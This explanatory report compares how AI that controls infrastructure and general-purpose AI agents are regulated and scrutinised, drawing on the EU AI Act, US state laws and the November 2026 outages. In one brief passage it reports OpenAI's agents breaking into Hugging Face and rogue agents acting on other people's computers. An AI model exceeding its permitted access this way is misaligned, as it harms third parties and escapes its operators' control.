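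A voluntary code of practice describes how companies can comply with the law. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), companies that follow the code must assign responsibility for overseeing risk, managing it, supporting and monitoring that work, and providing assurance. They must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power.

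Under the EU AI Act, whether an AI system is high-risk depends on its use. A system is high-risk if its intended purpose is listed in Annex III, which includes safety components in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. It is also high-risk if it is a product that EU law already requires an independent body to check, such as certain medical devices, or a safety component of such a product. The company that supplies a high-risk system (the "provider") must manage its risks, document it, keep records and design it so that people can oversee it. Bayern Innovativ's *EU Postpones AI Regulations for Critical Infrastructure* lists what network operators will have to do, including assigning qualified staff to supervise the AI and reporting serious incidents.

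The EU AI Act covers only software that infers how to produce its outputs. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) point out that not all automated decision-making does this. Boeing's MCAS and Knight Capital's router followed rules that people had written, so they would probably have fallen outside the Act.

### Why the high-risk rules are late

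An amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), delayed the high-risk duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The duties for general-purpose models kept their original timetable, as the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) notes. The developer of a chatbot's model will therefore have been subject to the Act for 28 months before the supplier of an AI safety system for a power grid has any high-risk duties.

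According to the amendment's preamble, the delay is due to late technical standards and guidance, and to member states that were slow to set up enforcement authorities. A company that follows an approved standard can presume that it complies with the law. Without standards, each supplier would have to work out for itself what "appropriate" accuracy or oversight means, and compliance would cost more. These reasons don't imply that infrastructure AI is less dangerous than lawmakers had thought. The rules for general-purpose models were probably easier to start on time because they apply to a few companies, all supervised by a single EU body, the Commission's AI Office.

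Many systems will be exempt from the high-risk rules even after 2027. A system already on the market when the rules take effect has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption covers a whole type and model, so a supplier that sells just one AI pressure controller in November 2027 can still sell identical ones in 2035 without meeting the high-risk requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The exemption spares utilities from replacing equipment that works, but it also gives suppliers a reason not to improve old designs.

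### What counts as a safety component

In infrastructure, only safety components are high-risk. The Act originally defined a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property, but did not define a safety function. Under the amended definition, a component has a safety function if its intended purpose, as determined by the provider, is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. The amendment also excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of convenience, efficiency, automation, performance optimisation, user assistance or quality control.

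Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, calls this a narrower test. A system still counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety, even if its purpose is only to save money. The water utility's pump scheduler exists to cut electricity bills, but it would probably count if its failure could leave a hospital without water. If a separate level switch reliably started the pumps in time, the supplier could argue that the scheduler's failure would endanger nobody. That seems sensible as long as somebody tests the switch. The clause about failure doesn't mention property, so an optimiser that could wreck expensive pumps without hurting anyone may be exempt.

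For an infrastructure system to be high-risk under the draft guidelines, a member state must also have designated its operator as a "critical entity" under a separate EU law, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*. The same controller could therefore be high-risk in one town but not in the next. Operators don't have to tell their suppliers that they have been designated, but they can require high-risk compliance in their contracts.

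Examples from the draft guidelines on the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page show that whether the law covers an AI system depends only partly on whether the system acts.

| Sector | High-risk in the draft | Not high-risk in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Road traffic | Adjusting traffic lights in response to traffic | Analysing traffic flow without changing any signals |
| Water | Sensing pressure in a water-pressure monitoring system | No example given |
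| Gas | No example given | Predicting pipeline maintenance while separate safety systems keep working |
| Electricity | Detecting anomalies to support decisions about load distribution or shutdown | Forecasting demand while separate systems handle safety |

Some of the distinctions are hard to follow. Detecting anomalies in grid data is high-risk when it supports critical decisions, but according to another example on the same page, it isn't high-risk when an operator checks the anomalies. Both conditions would usually hold in a control room. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* reports that, under the same draft, human involvement doesn't affect whether a system is high-risk.

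The Commission also gives the example of a system that forecasts imbalances between electricity supply and demand. It accepts that a malfunction could mislead operators and traders and affect the stability of the grid, but still considers the system not high-risk because the link to harm is indirect. This closely follows the granted-control view, since the system doesn't control any equipment. The Commission gives little weight to the possibility that operators and traders will act on a wrong forecast.

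The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission published the draft two months before the amended definition became law. The Florence School of Regulation's *The AI Act in the electricity sector* forecasts a final version by the end of 2026.

### Registers and impact assessments

Providers of most high-risk systems in Annex III must register them in an EU database, much of which the public will be able to read. The European Commission's *Article 49* requires infrastructure systems to be registered nationally instead, and its *Frequently Asked Questions* direct their providers to national authorities. *Article 49* doesn't specify whether the national registers must be public, which could affect how much attention these systems get.

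Read literally, the article could make an infrastructure system that its provider considers harmless easier for the public to find than a dangerous one. A provider that argues a system on the Annex III list isn't high-risk because it does only a minor task must register it in the EU database, and the text makes no exception for infrastructure. This will probably be rare, because McCann FitzGerald expects few infrastructure systems to qualify for the minor-task exemption. A demand-forecasting tool that isn't a safety component doesn't have to appear in either register.

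Infrastructure systems are also exempt from the fundamental-rights impact assessment. Public bodies and private providers of public services must carry out this assessment before they first use most other high-risk systems on the list. It must describe who the system could harm, how people will oversee it and how those affected can complain. The exemption is in the first paragraph of the European Commission's *Article 27*, and it still stands because the 2026 amendment changed only the fourth and fifth paragraphs.

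A system that chooses which districts lose power during a shortage could threaten people's rights by repeatedly cutting off the same poor district, even without breaking any safety limit. The assessment would be a natural place to notice this, but lawmakers may have thought that a system like a pump controller threatens people's safety more than their rights.

### Three US state laws for the largest developers

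Several US states have followed the general-capability view more closely. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of frontier models. A frontier model must pass the threshold of 10^26 calculations and be designed for general use, so a narrow model would fall outside the law however much computation it needed. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days.

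The law's threshold for catastrophic risk is high, broadly a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion of damage. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison of SB 53 with the EU's AI Act that found no duty to report near misses. The reports are exempt from California's public-records law, although the state will publish anonymised summaries.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require frontier developers with revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers,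 starting in 2028.

A power company that runs a small model doesn't fall under any of these laws. A large utility may pass the revenue threshold, but its model would be far below the computing threshold. An advanced chip that does 10^15 calculations a second would need more than 3,000 years to reach the threshold of 10^26, while the same chip might train a typical forecasting model in a day. Renting a frontier model doesn't make the utility a frontier developer either, because the duties belong to the company that trained the model.

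### Sector rules for aircraft, cars and trading

Older rules cover some narrow systems, and they usually apply whether or not the software uses AI. The EU relies on such rules for aircraft and cars. Most of the AI Act's high-risk provisions don't apply directly to AI in these products, and the EU plans to write equivalent requirements into each sector's laws. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that the 2026 amendment moved machinery into this group.

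**Aircraft.** In the United States, the FAA must approve an airliner's design before airlines can fly it. Under its safety rule, no single fault may cause a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing, and any such failure must be extremely improbable, which FAA guidance puts at about one per billion flight hours. The FAA approved the 737 MAX partly because Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly counteract an MCAS fault.

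In December 2020 Congress required aircraft manufacturers to tell the FAA about software that can move flight controls without a pilot's command. Engineers normally have to trace the most critical software back to written requirements, which is difficult for a neural network. The public can read a summary of the approved design and its limits, but the detailed safety analyses and source code usually stay confidential between the manufacturer and the FAA unless an accident investigation or Congress publishes parts of them.

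US manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and no federal agency approves driving software before sale. An order from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), first issued in 2021, requires companies to report certain crashes in which an automated system was operating within 30 seconds of the impact. The 2025 version gives them five days to report the most serious crashes. The order covers both driverless cars and driver-assistance systems that steer and control speed at the same time.

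NHTSA publishes the data, but a company can ask it to withhold the software version, the written account of the crash and whether the system was operating in conditions it was designed for. Outsiders can then count the crashes but often can't tell what went wrong.

**Trading.** The SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, applies to brokers that have access to an exchange or give customers access. Their systems must reject orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or that look like mistakes because of their size or price. The broker must control these checks itself, review them every year and have its chief executive certify them. Of the three, this rule is the closest to the granted-control view. A broker that let a general-purpose agent trade would need the same checks as one that used a 20-year-old program. Brokers must keep a written description of their controls for regulators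 but don't have to publish it, so the public usually learns about weak controls only after a failure, as it did with Knight.

Unlike the AI Act's high-risk track, these rules already apply, but each covers only its own sector. The market access rule, for example, would not stop an agent from disrupting a power grid, and it covers an agent's trading only when the orders pass through a broker.

### One forecasting job in a control room

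Suppose a company that runs a regional electricity network needs a forecast of the next day's demand every evening. It could buy a small model trained on past demand and weather, or rent a general-purpose agent that reads the same data, then writes and runs its own forecasting code. In both cases, an operator uses the forecast to plan the next day. The table assumes that a large frontier developer built the agent's model.

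| Whose duties | Small forecasting model | General-purpose agent |
|---|---|---|
| EU: developer of the model | None specific to the model | Documentation, copyright and training-data duties since August 2025, plus evaluation and incident reports if it poses systemic risk |
| EU: provider of the system | Almost none, since the draft guidelines don't treat demand forecasting as high-risk | Possibly the full high-risk duties from December 2027, depending on how the provider markets the agent |
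| New York: developer of the model | None under the RAISE Act | A published safety framework and incident reports within 72 hours, from January 2027 |
| New York: electricity company | A report on its use of AI twice a year | The same report |

The agent could be high-risk in the EU even though it does the same job as the small model. Under the draft guidelines, if a provider presents a system as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, regulators will treat those uses as part of its intended purpose. Excluding them in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising suggests otherwise. The small model's provider has described only one use, which the draft classes as not high-risk.

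If the company let whichever system it chose decide which districts to disconnect in a shortage, that system would probably be a safety component under EU law, because a wrong decision could endanger people who depend on electricity. If the system had not previously been high-risk, the company would take on the provider's duties by changing its purpose. The original provider would normally have to supply documentation and technical access, but under the 2026 amendment it would not have to if it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses. The company could then be responsible for showing that an agent is safe without knowing much about how its developer built or tested it.

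The two tracks also have different supervisors. The AI Office normally supervises both the model and the system if the same company built them. But high-risk infrastructure systems are an exception, so a national authority would supervise the agent while the AI Office supervised the model inside it. If a blackout resulted from a flaw in the model and the agent's excessive permissions, neither authority would oversee both causes.

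In New York, giving either the small model or the agent control over disconnections would not change who falls under the RAISE Act. It could, however, trigger mandatory cybersecurity standards from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which oversees the reliability of the high-voltage grid. These standards cover computer systems whose failure or misuse could affect that grid within 15 minutes. They would probably cover either system if it could open high-voltage circuit breakers, but probably not a next-day forecast that an operator reviews. The utility must protect the details of covered systems, so outsiders would be unlikely to learn of the change.

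## Whether, and why, AI in control of systems gets less public scrutiny than chatbots

Narrow AI in water plants, substations and buildings probably gets less public scrutiny than chatbots do. Confidentiality rules, for example, leave outsiders little to examine in the software that runs a power grid. The same is not true of self-driving cars and autonomous weapons, and since the summer of 2026 it has been hard to argue that AI agents get less scrutiny than chatbots. The evidence is thin and mostly indirect.

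Public scrutiny means attention from journalists, legislators, campaigners and ordinary people, while expert scrutiny is the work of crash investigators, auditors, safety engineers and specialist regulators. A system can get a lot of one and little of the other. The FAA approved the 737 MAX before the public had heard of its MCAS software, and after the crashes investigators in three countries analysed the software's behaviour second by second.

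### What studies of news coverage measure

Coverage of AI jumped after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) puts the monthly average across a set of news sites at 132 articles in the six months before the release and 842 afterwards. BuzzFeed's coverage roughly tripled, while five Indian sites that had published very little on AI increased theirs about tenfold. The release also seems to have raised interest in AI generally, so some of the extra articles may have been about kinds of AI other than chatbots.

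The count doesn't show how many of the articles were about AI that controls machines. Suppose that 40 of the 132 articles a month were, and that this doubled to 80 after the release. Their share would have fallen from 30% to under 10%, even though journalists were writing twice as many of them. People who complain that control systems get too little attention could mean either the share or the number of articles.

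Other studies have the same gap. *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (2024) covers only generative AI, so it can't compare chatbots with anything else. *Artificial Intelligence in Brazilian News* (2024) sorts articles into 19 topics, including new products and how-to guides (632 articles) and healthcare (86). It also finds that the coverage treats AI as a generic entity, so a reader might not learn whether a hospital's AI drafts letters or sets the dose on an infusion pump.

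A direct test would sample articles and record whether the AI in each one talks, advises or acts. If the sample came from a search for "AI", it would miss some relevant coverage, because a local newspaper can report a fault in a pump controller without using the term.

### Signs that chatbots get more attention

Narayanan and Kapoor made the best-known version of the claim in *‘AI Snake Oil’*, a Princeton Engineering interview from about two years after ChatGPT's release. Narayanan said that generative AI was in the news and was policymakers' main concern, while predictive AI was "invisibly making massively consequential decisions about people's lives". Their examples include software that helps decide who gets a job or bail, and a system that predicted a patient would need exactly 17 days in hospital. Some insurers then refused to pay for longer stays.

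This is the judgement of two well-informed researchers who were promoting a book on the subject, and it isn't based on a count. Predictive AI also overlaps only partly with AI that controls systems. A bail score that a judge reads is advice, but a prediction would control payments if an insurer's computer used it to stop them on day 17 without anyone reviewing the case.

International reviews of AI safety have also concentrated on general-purpose AI. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) leaves out narrow AI because general-purpose AI had progressed fastest and its risks were "less studied and understood", though it acknowledges that narrow AI can cause car crashes and harmful medical recommendations. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) narrowed the scope further, to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities.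 *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 contributors from 13 countries drew up, also excludes narrow systems such as self-driving cars.

These choices are weaker evidence of neglect than they seem. Leaving out narrow AI because its risks are better understood implies that experts had already studied it more. The reviews also address control. The Singapore document has a companion report on agents that begins with least privilege and also covers interruptibility and human oversight. Still, a minister who relied on these reviews would learn a lot about agents but very little about the software in a water plant.

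Developers publish little about the safety of their AI agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) records what was public about 30 prominent agents by the end of 2025. It has 45 entries for each agent, from its price to its emergency stop, based only on public material and corrections from the companies. No information was found for 135 of the 240 safety entries. According to the project's website, AI Agent Index, the developers of 25 agents disclosed no internal safety results, and 23 agents had no information about outside testing. Only ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use had their own safety documents.

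Leon Staufer explained in the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* that many developers document the language model but publish little about the agent they build on it, although the agent's tools, memory and planning also affect its safety. A company could therefore publish a long safety report on a model but nothing about what happens when that model can fill in forms and make purchases in a customer's browser.

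Developers had left out 43% of the safety information for chat-based agents, compared with 63% for agents that automate office work and 64% for browser agents, which generally act with the least supervision. The evidence here includes no closer comparison between AI that mainly talks and AI that mainly acts. It covers only five browser agents, so one well-documented product could have lowered the 64% figure by more than ten percentage points.

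The Index measures disclosure, which makes scrutiny possible, but it doesn't measure scrutiny itself. It also can't support claims about narrow AI, because Staufer and colleagues excluded agents that work in only one domain and those that companies use internally. Both criteria would exclude a grid operator's own dispatch software.

### Evidence that control attracts attention

Campaigners worried about AI control of weapons long before most people had used a chatbot. A coalition of non-governmental organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in 2013, and governments began discussing such weapons at the United Nations in Geneva the following year. Bengio said the 2025 review left out military AI because other forums exist for it.

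Self-driving cars have also had intense coverage. The death of Elaine Herzberg, who was hit by one in 2018, made news around the world. In October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, and California suspended the company's permits within weeks. Narrow AI directly controlled both cars, and each accident killed or injured an identifiable person on a public street.

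Infrastructure AI can attract attention before anything goes wrong. In September 2026 the US government unveiled SMART, an $875 million AI tool that predicts where air traffic will become congested. NewsChannel 5's *Questions swirl around FAA's new SMART AI system* reports that a team near Washington analyses about 200 data streams and sends recommendations to the FAA's command centre, which relays them to controllers. On 13 October, House Democrats asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to examine the software. They worried that it might interfere with controllers' decisions or invent safety-critical information.

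SMART drew this attention even though it only gives advice and controls no aircraft. It was more likely to attract notice than a pump scheduler because a cabinet secretary announced it as an AI system and nearly everyone who flies has a stake in it.

AI agents are now the strongest counterexample to the idea that AI in control of systems goes unnoticed. Staufer and colleagues found that more than twice as many research papers mentioned AI agents in 2025 as in the previous five years combined, and judged that OpenClaw had since raised public concern to a new high. Then OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Months later, general news outlets were still explaining the incident, as in IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026). The coverage was about what the agents had done to other people's computers, and very little of it was about anything they had written.

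### People use chatbots themselves

The simplest explanation for the remaining gap is that people use chatbots directly. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI's social effects, said in the institute's *Dispute over threat of extinction posed by artificial intelligence looms* (2023) that earlier AI had been "a largely invisible system" that people didn't interact with in a tangible way. According to Bengio, ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. Any user could notice it inventing a court case and tell a reporter, but people drinking tap water can't tell whether a person or a model chose the chlorine dose.

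The Brazilian figures fit this explanation, because articles about products and how to use them naturally interest potential users. The OpenClaw story fits too, since it began with a user whose inbox was disappearing. But most people who read about robotaxi crashes have never ridden in a robotaxi. Scrutiny may depend on whether people can see the system at work and imagine being hurt by it, and personal use is only one way for that to happen.

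### Private purchases and security secrecy

Most control software is never sold to the public. A utility chooses it through a tender, and the supplier may share test results under a contract that forbids publishing them. The Index figures partly support this explanation, since office agents, which companies buy, had much less public safety information than chat agents. But browser agents, which ordinary people can download, had even less, so private sale can't be the whole reason for poor disclosure.

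Systems that get little public scrutiny may still be tested privately. A large utility can run a supplier's software on its own records for a year before connecting it to a pump, which is a better test than most chatbot users could perform. A small utility may lack both the staff and the bargaining power to do this. The public can't tell which utilities have tested their software, and Connecticut's attorney general had much the same problem when he asked the state's regulator to find out what its utilities were doing.

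Security is also a legitimate reason to disclose little about these systems, and the EU's AI Act sends infrastructure systems to national registers instead of the main EU database. This secrecy limits scrutiny mostly until something fails. When the internal network of the US National Security Agency (NSA) broke down in November 2026, the agency gave a one-sentence statement about routine maintenance, and some Republican lawmakers demanded a briefing the same day. The lack of detail seems to have made people more curious.

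Secrecy prevents the slower kind of scrutiny, in which a journalist or academic compares many working systems and notices that they share a weakness.

### Accidents that nobody records as AI accidents

People tend to stop calling a technology AI once it works. Narayanan gave spellcheck and autocomplete as examples and hoped that people would stop calling self-driving cars AI too. If many people don't think of lane-keeping or automatic heating as AI, a survey of how much people worry about AI would not capture their feelings about those systems.

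The same habit could affect accident records. On 18 November 2025 a failure at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, left visitors with error pages for about two hours and ten minutes. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) traces the failure to an automatic update of the company's bot classifier, which uses AI models to distinguish automated visitors from human ones. The update went to data centres in hundreds of cities at once. Cloudflare described the event as a failed configuration change, and grouped it with a December outage that began with a change to a security tool.

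That was a reasonable description. The company didn't blame the models' judgement, and its remedy was to release such changes in stages, as CrowdStrike did after its own outage. The label made little difference to the repair, but it matters to anyone trying to count how often systems that contain AI cause outages, because a search for AI accidents could easily miss this one.

Failures of ordinary software can also be misfiled as AI failures. People often bring up MCAS and Knight Capital's router in arguments about AI, though neither contained machine learning. Without a settled rule for when software counts as AI, nobody can estimate the number of unrecorded AI accidents, so this explanation is plausible but unmeasured.

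### Specialist regulators

Some control systems attract less general attention because a specialist body, such as an aviation or market regulator, already oversees them. The work of these bodies is seldom labelled AI policy. A system they cover well is still scrutinized, even if the public rarely debates it. The 737 MAX investigations produced far more public detail about one narrow program than the Index found for most of its 30 agents.

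When chatbots appeared, no equivalent authority oversaw them, so questions about them went to legislators and the press. This may partly explain why they get more public scrutiny than AI that controls systems.

It is a weak reason for the public to relax about infrastructure, though. The detailed investigations of MCAS came after 346 people had died. A regulator may also know its industry thoroughly without having asked about AI. New York's utility regulator was one of the first to require regular reports on AI, and it did so only in September 2026.

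### The outages of November 2026

A run of failures in November 2026 is a case where the public did look hard at infrastructure. Khaleej Times' *Tech outage wave reaches US government; Trump says all is 'fine'* (2026) reports technology disruptions on every weekday from Thursday 12 to Tuesday 17 November. The affected organisations or their contractors gave the causes below, most of which are reported in the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* (2026).

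| Date | Organisation | What failed | Cause given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 November | Microsoft | Email and other services | A hidden defect that let certain loads overwhelm the servers |
| 13 November | FAA | Radio and radar feeds, leading to a halt in departures nationwide | Incompatible network equipment |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Some banking services | An internal software bug |
| 17 November | Apple | iCloud, Apple Pay and other services | An internal update |
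| 17 November | NSA | Classified internal network | Scheduled routine maintenance |

On the evening of 16 November Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, offered another explanation on Fox News. According to IBTimes UK's *Markwayne Mullin Cites 'Guy That's Very Smart With Tech' on AI Theory* (2026), an unnamed contact in the technology industry had told Mullin that "SI" (superintelligence) could be responsible. On this theory, programs that write and repair their own code set off further changes elsewhere and overload systems that weren't designed for such speed. Mullin said the theory made sense, but he named no program and offered no evidence that one was involved. CISA had told him that the failures were unrelated and that it saw no sign of a cyberattack.

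The remark itself became news. *Megyn Kelly rips Markwayne Mullin over tech outage remark* (Backus, 2026) reports that Kelly, a conservative commentator, criticised the secretary for repeating a poorly sourced theory on television.

The largest failure was much more ordinary. Instability spread across 17 of the FAA's 22 en route control centres at about 3:30 in the afternoon, and departures didn't resume until 8:15, according to Hanson (2026), *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*. The FAA's network contractor, L3Harris, blamed two types of router that could not work together. Replacing a copper circuit with fibre had made the conflict worse, and the network's own messages overloaded it. The disruption affected more than 18,000 flights and 1.5 million passengers over three days, according to The Straits Times' *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground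 stop*.

This account is not final. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which owns the maker of the newly installed device, says the device isn't a router and worked as configured. As of 30 November, the FAA had not independently confirmed the contractor's findings, according to KSL's *Cause of FAA systems failure that grounded flights nationwide identified, contractor says*. But the dispute is about which piece of network equipment was at fault, and neither side blames AI.

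Officials had issued denials before they offered explanations. Marcus Rogers, who directs a cyber forensics laboratory at Purdue University, asked how organisations that didn't know what had caused an outage could know that it wasn't a cyberattack. His criticism is fair for attacks, which can be hard to detect, but less convincing for SMART, because engineers can establish that a planning tool has no connection to a radio network without knowing what broke the network.

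AI probably played an indirect part in at least one failure. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, attributed the NSA outage to patches for a flaw in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. Researchers had discovered the flaw with the help of AI a month earlier. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, argued more broadly that AI now finds so many vulnerabilities that organisations must patch fragile systems all at once. In both accounts, people were in charge of the changes, and AI had increased the number they had to make. This explanation is better supported than the idea of a superintelligence rewriting code, although it doesn't explain the FAA's trouble with a fibre upgrade.

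How unusual the week was depends on which outages are counted. Nield (2026), in *'Plan for more disruption, not less'*, describes it as the worst week for major outages in 13 years. Rob Karas of CISA compared all network outages that week with the previous 52 weeks and found them up only "a little bit", according to MeriTalk's *CISA Official* (2026). Both can be true, because in a count of all outages, a halt to the nation's flights counts the same as an hour's trouble at a small internet provider.

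T.J. Marlin, who runs the AI company Guardrail Technologies, argued that so many failures at once were statistically improbable and pointed to a shared cause, possibly AI. If major outages were independent and averaged one a week, the chance of six or more in a given week would be about 0.06%, but the chance of at least one such week in 13 years (about 676 weeks) would be roughly one in three. If they averaged one every two weeks, that 13-year chance would be about 1%. Marlin's argument therefore depends on how often large outages normally happen, and Karas's count doesn't show this because it mixes large and small ones.
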